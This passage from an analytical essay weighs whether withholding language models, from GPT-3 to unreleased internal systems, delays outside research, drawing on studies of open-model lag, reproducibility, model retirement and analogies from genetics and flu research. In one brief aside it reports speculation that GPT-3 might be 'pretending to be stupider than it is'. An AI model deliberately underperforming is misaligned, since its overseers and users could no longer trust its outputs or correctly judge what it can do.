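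Tests with public questions may overstate the abilities of open models, because the models' developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Even ten months is less than half the time it took anyone to release a model equal to GPT-3.

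A company that withholds its weights today therefore gains months before others can download a similar model, whereas OpenAI gained almost two years. The developers of these open models have stayed close behind without the leaders' weights, which fits Cottier's view that a lack of weights is not what holds back a well-funded laboratory. But all these measurements start from the day a company makes its model public. If the company's staff have already been using the model for four months, an open-weight model that matches it four months after release arrives eight months after the staff began using theirs.

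### Models that only their makers use

Limits on release apply to outsiders. A company can refuse to sell a model, or keep it secret, and still let its own employees use it every day. OpenAI's staff were using GPT-3 through an internal tool months before the GPT-3 paper appeared. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that such use carries its own risks and that someone could steal the weights of an unreleased model. It wanted safety checks to begin well before a launch.

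In 2020, private use of GPT-3 gave OpenAI only a modest advantage in building its next model. GPT-3 was useful to study, but it could not do much of the research itself. By 2026, AI models were writing code and running experiments, so a company with the best model could use it to build an even better one.

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* gives one measure of the gap between internal use and public release. Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026. Four months later it still had not released the model to the public, although selected organisations could use it for security work. By then the US government had also limited the release of two other models.

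The gap remained large in the autumn. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who knew about the companies' internal debates and said that both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Some staff wanted to keep the most advanced models for internal use only, while others wanted to stop training new ones. The sources were anonymous, but the results of some unreleased models are public. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

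Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it was also responsible for its own use of its models. It said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. But slower releases would widen the gap unless OpenAI also slowed its internal use.

### Do withheld models speed up their owners?

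OpenAI has published the most detailed evidence. In September 2026, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing more code and running more experiments than before. Liberty's *Living One Model Ahead* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a person.

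The agents performed unevenly in OpenAI's November follow-up. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without human help, they completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed three quarters of the harder coding tasks involved in running models.

These figures make it likely that AI is speeding up research at OpenAI, but they don't measure how much. More code and more experiments don't necessarily bring proportionally more progress, and OpenAI itself expected the overall pace to rise by less than its figures for individual activities. Outsiders can also pay for capable agents, so the effect of restriction depends on how much faster a company works with its unreleased model than it would with the best public one.

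Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, came closest to answering this question. In a post that Liberty quotes, Sottiaux called the model Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". Sottiaux wrote that higher productivity had let the team bring some plans forward by six months, from mid-2027 to OpenAI's 2026 developer conference. This is direct testimony that an unreleased model gave its owner a lead. But it is also a manager's praise for a product that OpenAI was by then selling, and it concerns one team's plans, not the pace of AI research as a whole.

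Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company's unreleased model lets it do research 25% faster than it could with the best public model. In four months it does five months' work, so it gains one month on competitors who started at the same point. If it uses that lead to produce another model and keeps that private too, it can gain more. But if a shortage of computing power limits its research, as it did EleutherAI's, working faster may help little until it gets more chips.

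Withholding a model may also slow everyone else. AI Futures Notes points out that other developers could use a public model to automate their own research, or train their models on its output. It describes this as plausibly the biggest drawback of release, because it would bring advanced AI sooner and reduce the leader's advantage. So the critics' claim about delay is stronger for the best models of 2026 than it was for GPT-3. People work more slowly if they can't use a model that can do research, whereas GPT-3 was mainly an example of what to build, and its paper had already described it.

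The most advanced work takes place inside the company that has the model, so withholding the model from the public does not necessarily slow that work. In some ways the company may move faster. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, notes that a public launch takes a lot of work on safeguards, user interfaces and legal questions, and that staff could spend that time on the next model. However, a company loses sales while it waits, and it needs money for chips. Patel still thinks the leading companies will increasingly see more profit in reaching superintelligence first than in selling their current models, and therefore expects the gap between internal use and public release to grow. Even if the gap stays the same length, faster progress would make each month of it matter more.

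AI Futures Notes therefore recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. It concedes that delaying a release could be a useful step towards slowing the other two. But if a company delays only the release, the public and outside researchers fall behind while the company continues at full speed, which is bad both for people who want faster progress and for people who want more time to prepare.

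One way to avoid this is to restrict the company's own use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, proposed a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a developer could use a new model to help build a more capable one. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

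Patel would add the condition that the model be available to the public for at least 90 days before it helps build its successor. Patel argues that if a company doesn't trust a model with the public, it should not trust the model to create a more powerful one. The public version could refuse to help with advanced machine-learning research, so that foreign competitors could not use it to overtake companies waiting out the 90 days. Outsiders could still study the model and use it for most other work.

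## Did restriction slow research that studies the models?

Few academics could have built a model like GPT-3, even with OpenAI's code. According to Shevlane, a university's head of engineering told a senior OpenAI employee that universities spread the cost of computing over many papers, so it was hard to justify spending millions of dollars on one. Shevlane also reports that after the GPT-3 paper won a prize at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, a researcher complained on Twitter that no academic lab could have won it for that work. Several people he interviewed expected companies to build the large models and academics to help explain them. One predicted that university research would "predominantly contribute to our understanding".

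Academics who wanted to study language models needed access to ones that other people had built. Access varies in breadth (how many people can use a model) and depth (what they can do with it). OpenAI gradually made access to GPT-3 broad but kept it fairly shallow. The limits on breadth and depth delayed different kinds of research.

### Who got in

OpenAI ran a programme that gave academics free access to GPT-3. In September 2020 OpenAI wrote that the programme already had tens of thousands of applicants and was starting with "a very limited number of researchers". The programme prioritised proposals on fairness and representation.

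Gary Marcus, a psychologist and well-known critic of language models, could not get access to GPT-3. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) complained that OpenAI had put off their repeated requests indefinitely while giving the media wide access. Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague who had access, ran their prompts for them. GPT-3 wrote "You are now dead" in response to one prompt, in which a thirsty person with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it.

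Because Marcus and Davis were using borrowed access, they could test only a small number of examples, and they warned that they might have missed worse problems. The limited access also made the problems they found harder to interpret. When they turned the juice story into a multiple-choice question, GPT-3 correctly called the mixture safe. Marcus and Davis thought the model had very little sense of what its words meant, while an admirer could blame the wording of the first prompt. Hundreds of questions, each in several wordings, would have tested these two explanations better than a handful of stories.

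Other academics got around the waitlist. Raphaël Millière, a philosopher at Columbia University, reached GPT-3 through the game AI Dungeon and published its reply to essays that philosophers had written about it. But Millière admitted to choosing the best passages and said that a serious assessment needed the API, according to Synced's *As Its GPT-3 Model Wows the World*. "Unfortunately, most of us lack access," Millière added.

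Shevlane formed a more favourable impression. About four months into the beta, an OpenAI employee he calls Cameron told him that more than 15 universities were on the platform, and that some senior academics there oversaw ten projects each. Far more academics already had access than had received early copies of GPT-2. Others got access informally. One researcher complained on Twitter that everybody else seemed to have access, and the next day thanked OpenAI's chief technology officer for providing it. Shevlane got access after asking someone at OpenAI for an interview.

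He had no statistics on how many researchers had access, so the share of applicants who succeeded is unknown. The two accounts are compatible, since a few hundred academics could have been using GPT-3 while thousands waited. The informal route helped people who knew someone at OpenAI or could attract its attention. Neither account explains why Marcus had to wait, but when a company chooses who may test its model, people will suspect it of avoiding its harshest critics.

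The need for approval largely ended in November 2021, when researchers in 152 countries could sign up without it, but they still had quotas. One academic described a student who had to decide each month which experiments were worth running on the largest model. A research group with free access ran so many experiments that it became OpenAI's third-biggest customer for a couple of weeks, and the company had to explain how much this was costing.

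### What researchers did with the API

Researchers used the API for many kinds of work. Shevlane lists papers that tested GPT-3 on school mathematics, truthfulness in answering questions, and bias against Muslims. Min and colleagues studied which features of the worked examples in a prompt help the model. Perez and colleagues questioned the GPT-3 paper's main claim, that the model could learn a task from a few examples. They argued that its good results depended on people first trying out different prompts, which uses more information than the few examples in the final prompt. Another group used GPT-3 to write training data for a search system.

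OpenAI learned from some of this work. Cameron said the company's own researchers had tried to get GPT-3 to write software, but users who were better at designing prompts got much better code. Connor Leahy thought two junior researchers outside OpenAI were probably the most skilled users of GPT-3 in the world. OpenAI also added GPT-3 fine-tuning to the API, so researchers could upload examples and test the altered model, though it stayed on OpenAI's computers.

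OpenAI could have helped researchers study what people used GPT-3 for, but it did not. Every API request passed through its computers, so it could have published figures such as the share of requests that came from customer service or legal search. Shevlane points out that social scientists mostly studied harms that GPT-3's text might cause, such as convincing propaganda, and had little information about how its applications affected people. Publishing the weights would not have provided that information.

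### What needed the weights

An example from AI Dungeon shows the limits of studying a model only through prompts and replies. A programmer asked a character called John whether sets of brackets were balanced, meaning that every opening bracket had a closing one. John got some wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about dangerous AI, suggested that GPT-3 might be "pretending to be stupider than it is", because John was a character who would make mistakes. More replies from John could hardly settle whether GPT-3 had worked out the right answer and then written a wrong one.

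To investigate that, a researcher would want to see the model's activations, the numbers it computes in turning a prompt into a reply. Unlike the weights, the activations change with each prompt. GPT-3 computes them in a series of layers, each of which works on the results of the one before. OpenAI's API returned only the final output.

Leahy and colleagues at EleutherAI studied the layers of their own, smaller models. They trained a simple program to judge whether a text was funny, or rude, using only the activations of one layer. The program did better with deeper layers until the last one, where its performance collapsed. The model had evidently computed something about humour and rudeness, then discarded it before producing its output. Leahy told Shevlane that "99.9% of the interesting stuff" in GPT-3 was at this intermediate stage. That figure is rhetorical, but the experiment does show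 that a model's text can leave out information the model has computed.

Researchers who think they have found the part of a model responsible for a behaviour need to change that part's weights and see whether the behaviour changes. Otherwise they know only that the part is active when the behaviour occurs. Fine-tuning through the API did not allow this test because it adjusted the model as a whole.

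To answer some questions, researchers need copies of a model from different stages of its training. Researchers at DeepMind compared such copies of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. They found that it learned what the pieces were worth before basic openings, most of which it picked up in a short burst. Researchers at Anthropic compared versions of a large language model from before and after a sudden jump in its abilities. Such work may matter for safety, because developers who know how training produces an ability are more likely to notice or prevent a dangerous one.

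Releasing GPT-3's weights would have made some of this research possible, but not all of it.

| What a researcher wanted to do | Through GPT-3's API | With GPT-3's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Test its abilities and biases | Yes, within a quota | Yes, with enough hardware |
| Fine-tune it on new examples | Yes, on OpenAI's computers | Yes, with even more hardware |
| Read its activations | No | Yes |
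| Change chosen weights | No | Yes |
| Search its training data | No | No |
| Compare copies from different stages of training | No | Only if OpenAI released those copies too |
| Repeat an experiment years later | Only until OpenAI retired the model | Yes |

The lack of access to GPT-3's training data was a serious gap. One researcher told Shevlane that people were excited because GPT-3 seemed to do new things, but without the data nobody could tell whether an answer was new or "somewhere on the internet". Researchers could check this for GPT-J's arithmetic because that model's training text was public.

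An API can give researchers more access to a model than OpenAI's did. Shevlane suggested that OpenAI could let researchers search the training data without downloading it, and offer tens or hundreds of copies of the model from different stages of training. Public projects in the United States and Europe now let researchers read the activations of large open models over the internet. OpenAI therefore had options between the API it built and releasing the weights, although each would have cost money and made GPT-3 somewhat easier to copy.

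### Would a smaller model do?

None of the three experiments just described used GPT-3. One of Shevlane's interviewees, whom he calls Robin, thought the API's limits mattered less in practice than they seemed to, because so much about small, simple models was still unexplained. Researchers who study a model's inner workings could make progress on small models without access to the largest ones. Anyone could download GPT-2 from 2019 onward, so on this view withholding GPT-3 delayed these researchers very little.

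This is a good reply for early interpretability research, which was still developing its basic methods, but it is weaker for abilities that only large models have. A language researcher told Shevlane that GPT-3 had made some questions about smaller models feel "a little bit irrelevant", because they stopped mattering once a model was large enough. Two of the experiments did involve advanced systems, but they were run by the companies that owned those systems. Insiders could do this research, but outsiders without the same models could not check it.

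Researchers' later choices of model give some idea of how often small models are enough. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, published between 2018 and June 2026. They had an AI model list the language models each paper used. It was right about 95% of the time on 100 papers they checked by hand.

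Of the papers published since 2023, 53.6% used at least one open-weight model. Most of these models were small, even though researchers could download much larger ones for free. Among mentions for which the size was known, the median was 8 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of GPT-3's size, and 44% were of models with 7 or 8 billion.

Researchers who used small models may have found them sufficient, or may have been unable to run larger ones. Dong and colleagues found signs that resources mattered. They measured how unevenly papers were spread among institutions with the Gini index, which is 0 when all institutions have equal shares and 1 when a single institution has every paper. In 2026 the index was 0.90 for open models with more than 70 billion parameters, compared with 0.82 to 0.83 for both small open models and closed models. Papers on large open models were thus more concentrated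 than papers on closed models, which researchers use through an API. This supports OpenAI's argument in 2020 that an API would reach people who could not run GPT-3 themselves.

Papers from richer countries also used open-weight models more often. Where the share of papers using them was ten percentage points higher, income per person was 20% to 33% higher, depending on the year. The use of closed models had the weakest correlation with income, which Dong and colleagues thought was consistent with an API requiring no local computers. These are only correlations between countries, but they are a reason not to assume that open weights mainly help people with little money.

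### What scientists in other fields use

Outside language research, scientists rely even more on open and fairly small models. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined 522,248 papers that cited at least one of 1,629 large pretrained models, and separated those that used a model from those that only mentioned it. Since 2019, 78% of the models that scientists used had been open-weight, compared with 48% of the models in the collection. Scientists customised the model in 40% of the cases where they used an open one, and in 18% of the cases where they used a closed one.

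Openness may not be the reason these models were popular. Models that analyse images accounted for 62% of the use, and many of the most popular models were old, small and easy to run as well as open. Use of closed models also grew much faster from 2020 to 2023, by 423% a year compared with 24% for open ones, although it started from a very low level.

In 2024, nearly three quarters of the models that scientists used had fewer than 1 billion parameters. Trišović and colleagues suspected that using such small models was holding science back. Among papers from the same year and field, those that used a model ten times as large received 1.2 times as many citations and appeared in journals whose impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles) was 0.9 points higher.

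The researchers called this evidence suggestive, and it does not show that using a larger model made the research better. A rich laboratory can afford both a large model and the staff and equipment for an ambitious study. Reviewers may also find a paper more exciting because it uses the newest model. The statistical models behind the two figures explained only about 9% and 14% of the differences between papers. Even if larger models do lead to better research, something other than restriction may keep scientists from using them, since many are free to download.

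When scientists published work that used a model, the model was on average more than three years old, and in physics it was six. The seventeen months in which OpenAI required approval would have made little difference to a physicist who adopts models that slowly. The requirement mainly delayed the people who try a model first and show others what it can do.

### When the company retires the model

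In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would stop supporting the original Codex, a version of GPT-3 specialised for writing computer code and distinct from the current product of the same name. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts and described the figure as an undercount. Other scientists would no longer be able to rerun the experiments in those papers.

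After complaints about OpenAI's decision to shut down Codex, Sam Altman promised to keep the model available to researchers. "We didn’t realize how much people liked this model," he wrote, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*. But researchers had to apply, and OpenAI offered access only for a limited, unspecified period. A company can evidently damage research without meaning to when it retires a model.

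In July 2023, OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it would next shut down the original GPT-3 models, on 4 January 2024. A newer chat interface already handled 97% of the use of its GPT models, and OpenAI wanted to free up computing capacity. It gave six months' notice this time. However, programs that requested GPT-3 by its old names would automatically get replacement models, so a researcher who missed the notice could have rerun an old experiment on a different model without realising it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for those replacements. Anyone can still download and run the older GPT-2.

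Users had noticed changes even while GPT-3 was available. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes again asking the model the absurd question of why Donald Trump's tweets should affect prices in distant countries. GPT-3 had earlier made up explanations involving corn, krill and North Korean mobile phones. Now it consistently gave the sensible answer that there was no known reason for the correlation. OpenAI may have improved the model generally, since it was offering the better-behaved InstructGPT by then. Without the weights, an outsider could not tell whether OpenAI had also corrected particular answers that critics had made famous.

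The same thing is happening to a large part of language research. Dong and colleagues found that 47.8% of papers since 2023 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and 95% of those papers used one from OpenAI. By June 2026, 71.6% of the papers with closed models had used at least one that was since deprecated, meaning that its owner had announced its retirement. Many deprecated models still work for a time, but 34.3% of the papers had used a model that was shut down by then. In 1,348 papers, every closed model from these companies had been shut down.

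These figures are already out of date. OpenAI scheduled the last versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, two of the models researchers used most, for shutdown on 23 October 2026. It plans to retire the remaining versions of GPT-4o, which appeared in about 6,500 papers, on 14 January 2027. Only 14% of researchers' mentions of closed models specified the exact version, which makes the damage harder to assess.

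### Can anyone repeat the results?

A result that nobody can repeat may still be correct, so it also matters how often results fail to reproduce when the models are available. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, collected 85 papers from two 2024 software engineering conferences. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 came with code and data that looked complete. Only five of those 18 were usable. Dong and colleagues describe the result too broadly when they cite the study as showing that none of 85 papers relying on OpenAI's models could be fully reproduced.

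Angermeir and colleagues repeated the experiments in those five papers up to 30 times each, with a limit of $500 per paper. They could not fully reproduce the results of any paper. In two papers, most of the original results fell within the range of the new ones, and in the other three, most did not. One paper reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly into other programming languages. In 15 new runs, it never translated more than 56% correctly. The original paper did not say which version of GPT-4 it used, so the model may have changed, or the first result may have been wrong.

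Five papers are too few to give a failure rate for the whole field, but the study is better evidence of why researchers could not try to repeat the others. Of the 85 papers, 35 provided no code or data, and another 15 left out too much for anyone to reconstruct the experiment. Retired models affected at least four of the 18 that had looked usable, and this was the only obstacle specific to commercial models. Open weights would have kept the same model version available, but they would not have replaced missing code. Angermeir and colleagues did not test a similar group of papers based on open-weight models, so they could not say how much closed models worsened reproducibility.

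### Are closed models fit for research at all?

In March 2026, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues argued in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates a model, compares it with others or explains its behaviour. Catherine Arnett works at EleutherAI, which has long campaigned for open models, but the argument does not depend on EleutherAI's other views.

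One objection to closed models is that they may change while their names stay the same. On a test of recognising primes, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. A score published in April may therefore no longer apply to the model offered under the same name in July.

They also point out that a modern chatbot is more than a language model, because the company may add hidden instructions, a filter, a web search or a calculator. If the chatbot does well at arithmetic, a researcher cannot tell whether the language model or the calculator did the work. Comparing two such products shows which one did better that day, but not why.

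Their remaining objection is that closed models withhold information. Suppose a story says that Marissa forgot her pillow on a camping trip and filled an old sweater with something to use instead. A researcher may want to know whether a model gives "leaves", which would work, a higher probability as the next word than "water", which would not. With an open model, the researcher can look up both probabilities. A closed model usually gives only the text it generates. Asking it which word is better instead tests how well it answers questions about language, which tends to favour larger and more heavily fine-tuned models.

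Far more people can use a leading model now than in 2020, but by these standards GPT-3 was a better research tool than many of its successors. Michaelov and colleagues describe the original GPT-3 as a language model without such additions, although Meta's researchers had suspected that OpenAI was adding safety controls. Michaelov's team knows of no closed model since GPT-3 and its contemporary Jurassic-1 that provides the probabilities of words the researcher chooses. OpenAI is also ending the self-service fine-tuning that let outsiders adapt its models, and existing customers cannot start new jobs after 6 January 2027.

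One objection to avoiding closed models is that the best models are closed, so researchers who avoid them will miss what AI can do. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for some purposes. A single success proves that a system can do a task, and a single harmful answer proves that it can do harm, even if the model later changes. A mathematical proof is valid whichever model found it. Researchers who study how the public uses AI should study the products the public uses. But Michaelov and colleagues doubt general claims that one closed model is better than another, unless researchers have dealt with hidden changes and components.

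Another reply is that closed models are cheap and easy to use, while open ones need hardware and expertise. Michaelov and colleagues answer that easy research has little value if nobody can rely on its conclusions. They add that free software, inexpensive hosting companies and the public services for reading activations have made open models easier to use. This answer is more convincing for universities in rich countries than for the poorer institutions in Dong and colleagues' data.

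Research on closed models can still teach us something lasting, and the argument goes too far if it implies otherwise. The mathematics problems that Hendrycks and colleagues gave to GPT-3 can be given to any later model, and a bias that appears in model after model is worth knowing about even if nobody can rerun the first test. The argument is much more convincing about small differences between closed models, where an unannounced update could reverse the result. Michaelov and colleagues are right that researchers can't explain a model from its internal workings if the model is closed. They also concede that such research sometimes needs the training data or code as well as the weights.

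### How much sooner?

Nobody has measured how much earlier any discovery about language models would have come if OpenAI had released GPT-3's weights. Only the waits for access are known, and they were at most about seventeen months for the API in supported countries and almost two years for the weights of a model as large as GPT-3.

A two-year wait for access may delay a discovery by less than two years, because somebody else may make it on a smaller model or inside a company. The delay can also be longer, if a student who can't get access chooses another subject and never comes back. Ben Cottier estimates that making models downloadable would at least double the amount of research on them, but this doesn't establish how long restriction delays discoveries, since several of the papers may find the same thing.

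A convincing study would need to compare researchers who differed only in their access to GPT-3. In 2020, OpenAI had tens of thousands of applicants and very few places. If it had chosen among qualified applicants by lottery, anyone could later have compared what those who got access and those who didn't published. Instead it chose by topic and, in some cases, by acquaintance, so the two groups probably differed in other ways too. Economists have been able to do more convincing studies in biology, where access to some research tools changed suddenly for reasons that had little to do with the researchers.

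## What other sciences show about restricted research tools

In February 2001 the publicly funded Human Genome Project and a rival company, Celera, each published a draft of the human genome, the full set of human genes. Members of the public project posted their data online within 24 hours for anyone to use, while Celera sold access to its data. Celera then stopped sequencing, but the public project continued and by 2003 had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft. In the meantime Celera controlled the data on 1,682 genes, while data on thousands of others were free.

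*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) uses the split between the two genome teams to measure how far restriction holds back later research.

### Genes under one company's control

Celera's terms were fairly mild for academics, who could view the data for free and publish what they found but could not pass the data on. Commercial users had to negotiate a licence. Celera also sold the data to larger institutions, charging universities $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory and drug companies $5 million to $15 million a year. The buyers knew that the same data would be free by 2003 but, according to Celera's head, Craig Venter, they "didn't want to wait for it".

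Research on Celera's genes still lagged. From 2001 to 2009, scientists published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to human traits or diseases, compared with 2.1 for each of the 2,851 other genes first read in the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others.

Celera's terms explain only part of this gap. Some scientists in the public project had targeted genes of known medical importance first, so Celera's genes were less promising on average. Williams therefore adjusted for how much scientists had published about each gene before 2001. She estimates the remaining loss at 20% to 30% across her measures, although her results imply only 12% to 15% for the number of papers alone.

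Williams also followed the same genes over time. Scientists published more about a gene in the first year after Celera lost control of it, and they kept publishing at the higher rate. If they had merely been holding back finished papers until then, the rate would have jumped and then fallen.

The cleanest test compared Celera's genes with each other. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier interest in a gene did not predict the year it was sequenced. The two groups soon had similar numbers of new papers per gene. But scientists still knew less about the genes that Celera had controlled for the extra year, and were less likely to have linked them to any trait or disease. Williams could not rule out that the extra year of restriction permanently set research back by a full year. The gap was statistically significant in only four of the years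 she studied, so the loss may also have been smaller. Even so, this is good evidence for the critics' claim that a short restriction can cause a lasting delay.

The loss on individual genes may overstate the loss to genetics as a whole, because a scientist deterred by Celera's terms may have made discoveries about another gene instead. Celera may also have sped up the sequencing of the human genome. The public project had aimed to finish by 2005, but announced a deadline of 2003 after Celera said it would finish in three years. Williams did not weigh that benefit against the harm from the restrictions. OpenAI's defenders could similarly argue that if the company would not have built GPT-3 without the prospect of controlling it, researchers were better off with a restricted GPT-3 than with none.

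### Patents that made little difference

Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, looked for similar damage from patents on human genes. They linked the genes named in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications to later research and investment. Patented genes had looked more valuable before anyone patented them, so a simple comparison with other genes would have been misleading. After allowing for this in two ways, they found that gene patents had on average "no quantitatively important effect" on later innovation.

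This does not contradict the Celera study, because Celera relied on contracts rather than patents to control its data. Patent applicants have to describe their inventions, so other scientists can read about a patented gene, and the owner may never enforce the patent against them. Celera made people accept a contract before they could see its data, and one scientist told Williams she was unsure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Williams also cites surveys suggesting that biomedical researchers choose different projects when they have trouble getting materials, data or software.

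GPT-3 falls between a patented invention and Celera's genome database. The GPT-3 paper served companies building rival models much as a patent's description does, but people who wanted to study GPT-3 itself were more like Celera's users.

### Easier access to mice

The chemical company DuPont controlled and enforced patents on two methods of engineering laboratory mice. The Onco method adds genes that make a mouse prone to diseases such as cancer, and the Cre-lox method switches off a gene only in chosen tissues. For most of the 1990s, researchers needed a licence from DuPont to use such mice legally. The licence required them to report their progress every year, limit their sharing of mice with colleagues, and promise DuPont revenue from any resulting commercial product. Very few researchers signed. Making a new mouse took at least 18 months and could still infringe the patents.

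The US National Institutes of Health reached agreements with DuPont on Cre-lox mice in July 1998 and on Onco mice a year later. Under these agreements, academics needed only a one-page form and a small fee to use the mice. Few people had expected such broad agreements at that time, so academics probably had not been postponing projects to wait for them.

Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, compared these mice with others that had always been easy to get. The most useful comparison was with "knock-out" mice, in which scientists have deleted a gene. The University of Utah held a patent on that method but never enforced it. For more than 2,000 mice, they counted how often later papers cited the article that first described the mouse, before and after the agreements.

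Citations for the DuPont mice rose by 20% to 40% relative to the others, according to Williams, who cites an earlier draft of the study. Most of the extra citations came from scientists or institutions that had not cited the mouse before, in papers on topics not previously linked to it. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) explains why newcomers gained most. A laboratory that already has a mouse can continue its existing work, but a new laboratory with an unusual idea will not pay a high price for an experiment that may lead nowhere.

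The mouse study suggests that a restriction is most likely to prevent the work of people who want to explore a tool. This is a reason to worry about how OpenAI chose its first academic users. It judged their research proposals, which works against people who want to explore, because they often can't say in advance what they will find.

The agreement also had different effects on research with the two kinds of DuPont mice. Scientists could already get Onco mice from the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier that had defied DuPont, but they risked a lawsuit, especially if their work had practical uses. When the agreement removed that risk, citations rose in applied journals. Cre-lox mice had been hard to get at all, and the increase in their citations came in basic research. By analogy, withholding GPT-3's weights should have harmed research on how the model works more than the development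 of applications, which people could build through the API.

Cheaper access does not seem to have discouraged scientists from making new mice of either kind. That result is less reassuring for AI companies. A university scientist may engineer a mouse mainly to use it in research, whereas OpenAI was counting on GPT-3 revenue to help pay for later work.

Legal permission to use a research material is not always enough, because somebody also has to keep the material and supply it. Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern studied biological resource centres, which check and distribute research materials. MIT News' *Research goes viral* describes these centres as "living libraries" for life scientists. In *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, Furman and Stern used cases in which materials moved between institutions for reasons unrelated to their scientific importance, so that they could separate the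 centres' effect from the tendency of important materials to end up there. Murray and colleagues report that Furman and Stern found a positive and significant effect on later research.

A similar library could let approved researchers repeat old experiments on retired language models. OpenAI could have deposited GPT-3 with a trusted institution before retiring it in January 2024. Publishing the weights would also have let researchers repeat those experiments, but OpenAI would have given up control of the model.

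### A pause for safety

Celera and DuPont restricted access mainly to make money, but the motive in the bird flu dispute of 2011 and 2012 was safety. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in the United States and Japan had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than 60% of the people it infected but rarely passed from one person to another. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains that the scientists wanted to identify genetic changes that health officials could watch for in wild viruses. A US government advisory board feared that the same information would help someone make a weapon.

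In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the two papers without their methods and giving the details to authorised researchers, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. OpenAI did almost the reverse with GPT-3, publishing most of the method and withholding the model. The journals published both papers in full in 2012.

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to a 60-day pause in experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* reports that the pause lasted a year. By autumn, three leading researchers wanted to resume, saying that some countries had met the conditions for doing so and others were close.

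Nobody seems to have measured how much harm the pause did. It delayed a narrow set of experiments and any warning signs they might have revealed. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* points out that every mutation in Fouchier's virus already existed in nature, although not all in one strain, so those signs could have been urgent. The delay would have done the most harm if an H5N1 pandemic had occurred during the pause, and it was partly luck that none did.

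The pause shows how easily a temporary restriction can outlast its original deadline. Unlike OpenAI's restriction, which did not apply to its own staff, the pause covered the scientists who had made the viruses.

### When Meta released LLaMA

One study, *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025), examined whether language-model researchers became more active after Meta made the weights of its model LLaMA available to researchers on 24 February 2023. It used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare about 6,400 people who had contributed code to papers on language models with about 4,800 programmers who had worked on software unrelated to AI. It excluded Meta's employees.

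Activity among the language-model researchers fell in the week of the release, perhaps because they were trying out LLaMA, and then rose. Habibi estimates the increase at 40% to 140% relative to the other programmers, depending on the period and the method. When Habibi counted only changes to public code, the increase was clear among academics but not among industry researchers.

These percentages make the effect sound larger than it is, because Habibi's main method averages each person's change relative to that person's earlier activity. Someone who goes from one contribution a week to three counts as much as someone who goes from 20 to 60. The average researcher made about 0.8 more contributions a week. Contributions also include small code changes and replies to bug reports, so they measure effort better than discovery.

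LLaMA may not have caused the whole increase either. ChatGPT had appeared three months earlier, and OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three weeks after LLaMA. The researchers' activity was already rising somewhat before LLaMA's release. Habibi still found an increase, though a smaller one, when the comparison stopped the day before GPT-4 came out. But programmers outside AI are a poor guide to what language-model researchers would have done that spring without LLaMA. Habibi also had no data on who had used LLaMA, and accepts that the study cannot support strong causal claims.

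Even a perfect study of LLaMA might not apply to GPT-3. Habibi studied 86 models and found that developers were less likely to release a model the further it was ahead of the best open one. Each extra 10 points on a 100-point test was associated with a chance of release 10 to 11 percentage points lower. Evidence about releases therefore comes mostly from models without a large lead, but GPT-3 was far ahead of anything researchers could download in 2020.

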